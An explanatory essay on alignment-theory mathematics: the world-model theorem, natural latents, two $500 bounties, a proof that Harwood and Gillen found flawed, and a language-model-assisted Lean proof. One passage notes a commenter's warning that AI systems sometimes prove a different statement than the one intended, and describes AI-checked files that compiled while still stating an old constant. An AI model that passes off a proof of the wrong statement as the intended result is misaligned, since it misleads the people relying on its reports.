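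Some of the sample projects made it much clearer than others what would count as a solution. One was to extend a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd from a single step to several, or to adapt it to changes in utility instead of entropy. Another was to formalize "the fragility of value", the idea that leaving out even a small part of what people value could lead to a terrible future. Like many of the boxes in the 2014 agenda, that project called for a definition.

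A third project was to review the literature on when utility functions are compatible with the rewards used in reinforcement learning. A commenter who had written on a related question with Hutter replied that, in one general setting, using rewards is about the same as assuming a continuous utility function. He said this mostly settled the question for him. This useful feedback came before the applicants had started.

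### The world-model theorem

Altair asked in 2023 how one could prove that a system must build a model of its world to succeed in a wide range of worlds. By 2025, Richens and co-authors had proved a theorem of this kind in *General Agents Need World Models*. They showed that if an agent can achieve every goal in a certain set, its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, contains enough information to reconstruct the whole environment.

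A made-up example shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model. A lever rings a bell with some fixed probability, which an observer wants to find without touching the lever or looking inside the agent. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent must choose between the goals "at most $k$ rings" and "more than $k$ rings". A competent agent chooses the likelier one. If it chooses "more than 6" when $k$ is 6 but "at most 7" when $k$ is 7, the probability must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a thousand pulls, the same method finds the probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

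Few real agents face a series of choices like this. Dovetail asked fellows to find a more plausible set of goals that leads to the same conclusion, possibly by assuming more about the environment.

This is a much easier place to start than Altair's original question because the theorem already defines an agent, a goal and an environment exactly. A fellow can remove some of the goals and find the first step of the proof that fails. Either that step can be repaired, or it suggests an environment in which the agent could do well without revealing how the environment works. Any mathematician can check the new proof, although people may still disagree about which goals are plausible.

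The observer can reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices, but this doesn't prove that the agent contains a separate model that it consults when planning. Proof of such a model would be more useful for safety, because engineers could then look for it.

### Natural latents

Another of Dovetail's sample projects was a problem from Wentworth and Lorell, who study when one agent's concepts translate into another's. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they considered two agents who make identical predictions but explain their observations with different latents, or hidden variables, and asked when one agent can be sure that its latents can be expressed in terms of the other's. This is close to the 2014 problem of ontology identification, in which a system has to find people's concepts in its own model of the world.

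Their answer is that a latent translates if it is "natural". For two observed variables $X$ and $Y$, a natural latent $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows $\Lambda$, $X$ and $Y$ are independent.
- Redundancy: $X$ alone reveals everything about $\Lambda$ that $X$ and $Y$ reveal together, and so does $Y$ alone.

*Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with a die of unknown bias. Let $X$ be the first thousand rolls and $Y$ the next thousand. $X$ helps to predict $Y$ only because it is evidence about the bias, and either set of rolls is enough to estimate the bias well. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

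The redundancy condition has a deterministic version and a stochastic one. Suppose two cards have two digits each. The first digit is the same on both cards, and the second digits are independent. The shared digit is a deterministic natural latent, because anyone who sees either card knows it exactly. Now let the latent be the shared digit together with the result of an unseen coin toss. The cards are still independent given this latent, and someone who has seen one card learns nothing more about the latent from the other. But neither card determines the latent, because neither reveals the coin toss. Such a latent is called stochastic, and dropping the coin toss makes it deterministic.

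When the conditions hold exactly, the existence of a stochastic natural latent always implies that a deterministic one exists. In *\$500 Bounty Problem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offered \$500 in April for a proof that this is still true when the conditions hold only approximately, with a stochastic latent of error $\epsilon$ always implying a deterministic one of error about $\epsilon$. They would accept $2\epsilon$ or $3\epsilon$, and might pay part of the money for a counterexample. They wanted the result because deterministic latents are simpler to work with.

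The biased die shows the difficulty. A few hundred rolls determine the first digit or so of the bias but not the fifth. If the latent keeps too many digits, the rolls no longer determine it, but if it keeps too few, the two sets of rolls are still noticeably dependent given the latent. A proof has to show that a good enough compromise always exists.

The bounty was far easier to judge than the contest on the shutdown problem, which a panel had judged. Wentworth and Lorell kept the right to decide how large a multiple of $\epsilon$ to accept and how much a counterexample would be worth, but anyone who knew the mathematics could check whether a proof was correct.

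### Searching small cases by computer

One can measure the errors in bits. $H(\Lambda \mid X)$ is how much remains unknown about $\Lambda$ to someone who knows $X$, and $I(X;Y \mid \Lambda)$ is how much $X$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who knows $\Lambda$. Most of the later work added up the errors for each kind of latent:

$$\text{Stochastic error} = I(X;Y \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;Y \mid X) + I(\Lambda;X \mid Y)$$

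$$\text{Deterministic error} = I(X;Y \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda \mid X) + H(\Lambda \mid Y)$$

Let $X$ be a fair coin and $Y$ a second coin that matches it 89% of the time. One possible latent is a constant, which reveals nothing. Another is a copy of $X$. A third is a noisy label, which matches the coins 95% of the time when they agree and is random when they differ.

| Latent | Stochastic error | Deterministic error |
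|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy of $X$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisy label | 0.275 | 1.00 |

Every deterministic latent has an error of at least 0.50 here, about 1.82 times the error of the noisy label. The conjecture is that this ratio never exceeds some fixed limit, whatever $X$ and $Y$ are.

A latent with two values for a pair of coins can be described by four probabilities, one for each way the coins can land. For a Dovetail project, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) used a program that adjusted these probabilities until the error stopped falling, then changed the coins and started again. They found no ratio above about 1.82 for variables with two values. For three values, the highest reliable ratios were about 1.79, but the program often got stuck on latents that weren't the best available, and this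 problem quickly got worse with more values.

Harwood and Gillen also came close to a complete proof for two fair coins. They found a formula for the best noisy label and showed that small changes make it worse, but did not prove that it beats every other possible label.

They hoped to extend this by showing that the stochastic error can't be much smaller than the error of the constant or of a copy. A commenter gave a counterexample showing that this is false in general. Let $X$ and $Y$ be strings of $2k$ bits with the same first half and independent second halves. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, with no error of either kind, but the constant and the copies each have an error of $k$ bits. Harwood and Gillen accepted the point. The short comment would have saved another newcomer weeks of work.

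### A proof that failed

They had meant to try for the \$500 bounty in 2025, but just before they started, Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). Nobody had claimed the money in four months, and Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of that time working on the problem themselves. They proved a bound of $9\epsilon$ and closed the bounty.

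Harwood and Gillen decided to work through the proof and try to improve the 9. After about twenty hours they found a fatal flaw.

The flaw was in a step called resampling. A reader had illustrated the theory with a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. Resampling replaces the true temperature with one drawn at random from those that are likely given the state of the mirror. If you know the state of the mirror, you then learn nothing more about the new temperature by checking for goose pimples, so one of the redundancy conditions holds perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that resampling increases the other errors by at most a fixed multiple.

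Harwood and Gillen's program found distributions that broke this limit, with almost all the probability on a single outcome. One of the pair was so sure this was a numerical error that he spent a full day looking for the bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and had also dismissed them as numerical errors. When they looked more closely, they found that the error could grow without limit and that their argument had used an approximation outside the range where it holds. They were over 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

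This is one of the clearest cases in the field of newcomers correcting the people who set the problem. Harwood and Gillen could do it because the disputed claim was an inequality between numbers that a computer can calculate, so nobody had to agree with them about what a concept is. They couldn't simply trust their software, though, since they also found a bug in SymPy, which they were using for exact arithmetic.

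The counterexamples refuted the resampling step but not the conjecture. As of January 2026, Harwood and Gillen still thought the conjecture was true and guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

### The constant 1,771

It took seven months. In August, Lorell (2026) announced in *Redux* that he had produced a proof in about a month with the help of language models. The proof, written in the proof assistant Lean, shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has an error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one.

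That is far from the 2 or 3 that the bounty asked for, but no limit had been established before. Lorell described the proof as unfit for human readers and didn't write it out in prose. He hadn't examined its details carefully, and he hoped that a simpler proof would explain why the problem had been so hard. So the theorem is probably true, but for now the proof doesn't help anyone understand natural latents.

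Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It can't check that the author meant that statement, and a commenter warned that AI systems sometimes prove something else. The best evidence against this came from a reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. This reader used Lorell's files and a little connecting code to prove that version too, then ran the result through a stricter checker. Someone else had asked two AI models to look for tricks in the proof. They found none, but this is weaker evidence because both could overlook the same thing.

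Another reader's experience shows why the formal check mattered. This reader had Anthropic's Fable work on the same problem for about two weeks, and it produced an argument for a similar result. While trying to formalize the argument in Lean, Fable found and fixed flaws in it dozens of times. The reader eventually gave up, no longer able to tell how much of the argument was real.

Within about two weeks, readers reported reducing the constant from 1,771 to 698, using Fable, and then to 96. Claude Opus 5 checked the files for 698 and found that they compiled but that their main theorem still had the old constant. One reader also reported a Lean proof that the constant can't be lower than 1.948. If that is right, Harwood and Gillen's search led to the right conclusion about the conjecture but missed the worst cases.

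Two other attempts went wrong. A reader used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of variables, and noticed only after posting that the proof covered a weaker kind of natural latent than he intended. He later added the stronger kind. He had also hoped for a more demanding version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent must leave no more dependence between $X$ and $Y$ than the stochastic one does. Claude Opus 5 refuted this with a simple example, which works for the two coins above.

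Let the stochastic latent show $X$ 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. It leaves slightly less dependence than the constant does, which rules out the constant. The stochastic latent has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits, while every other deterministic latent has an error of at least 0.50 bits, 100 times as much. Showing $X$ less often can make this ratio as large as we like. The reader agreed that his version was false.

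Early in 2025 Altair asked contractors about putting two known theorems into Lean and decided it would cost far too much. A year and a half later, readers were doing comparable work in their spare time. Checking is now much faster for anyone whose problem is precise enough to write in Lean, but this doesn't help someone still looking for a definition of optimization.

### Shared information and the second bounty

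In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered another \$500 for a related theorem. They call a variable a redund of two variables $X$ and $Y$ if $X$ and $Y$ each reveal the same information about it. They wanted a proof that any two variables have a maximal redund, one that contains approximately all the information in every other redund. Such a theorem would also have solved the original bounty problem.

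A reader pointed out that this generalizes an existing idea, Gács–Körner common information, and that information theorists had long struggled with similar questions. Another reader, Grisha Pochuev, later posted a counterexample. Let $X$ be a string of 1,000 random bits, and let $Y$ be a copy of $X$ that is completely erased one time in a thousand. Each bit is nearly a redund, with an error of 0.001, because $Y$ almost always contains it. A maximal redund must contain all 1,000 bits. But when $Y$ is erased, all 1,000 are missing together, so the error is about 1 bit, and it grows without limit as the string gets longer.

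Making the redund go blank whenever $Y$ does doesn't avoid the problem, because $X$ doesn't reveal when $Y$ goes blank. This uncertainty alone amounts to about 0.011 bits, eleven times the permitted error, and the multiple grows without limit as erasures become rarer. The argument looks sound, and it rules out the theorem in the form Wentworth and Lorell proposed, though a version with a different definition of the permitted error might survive.

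### From invented distributions to real data

Newcomers got clear and often rapid feedback on the mathematics from these exchanges, but much less on whether natural latents are the right account of concepts. When Wentworth and Lorell announced the proof that later failed, they expected the result to underpin almost all their later work on the subject. The reader who generalized Lorell's theorem enjoyed the challenge but didn't think it particularly important for the wider research programme.

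The computer searches can't settle that disagreement, because they used invented distributions in which each variable had two or three values. Wentworth and Lorell suggested looking for stochastic latents in real datasets by searching for three variables such that each one makes the other two nearly independent. A reader of the second bounty proposed training functions to find the shared information in many sets of variables, and guessed that real data would be no stranger than the sets a programmer could invent. Someone would still have to choose which measurements to treat as $X$ and $Y$ and then show that the latents they found match concepts people use, and neither bounty offered money for that work.
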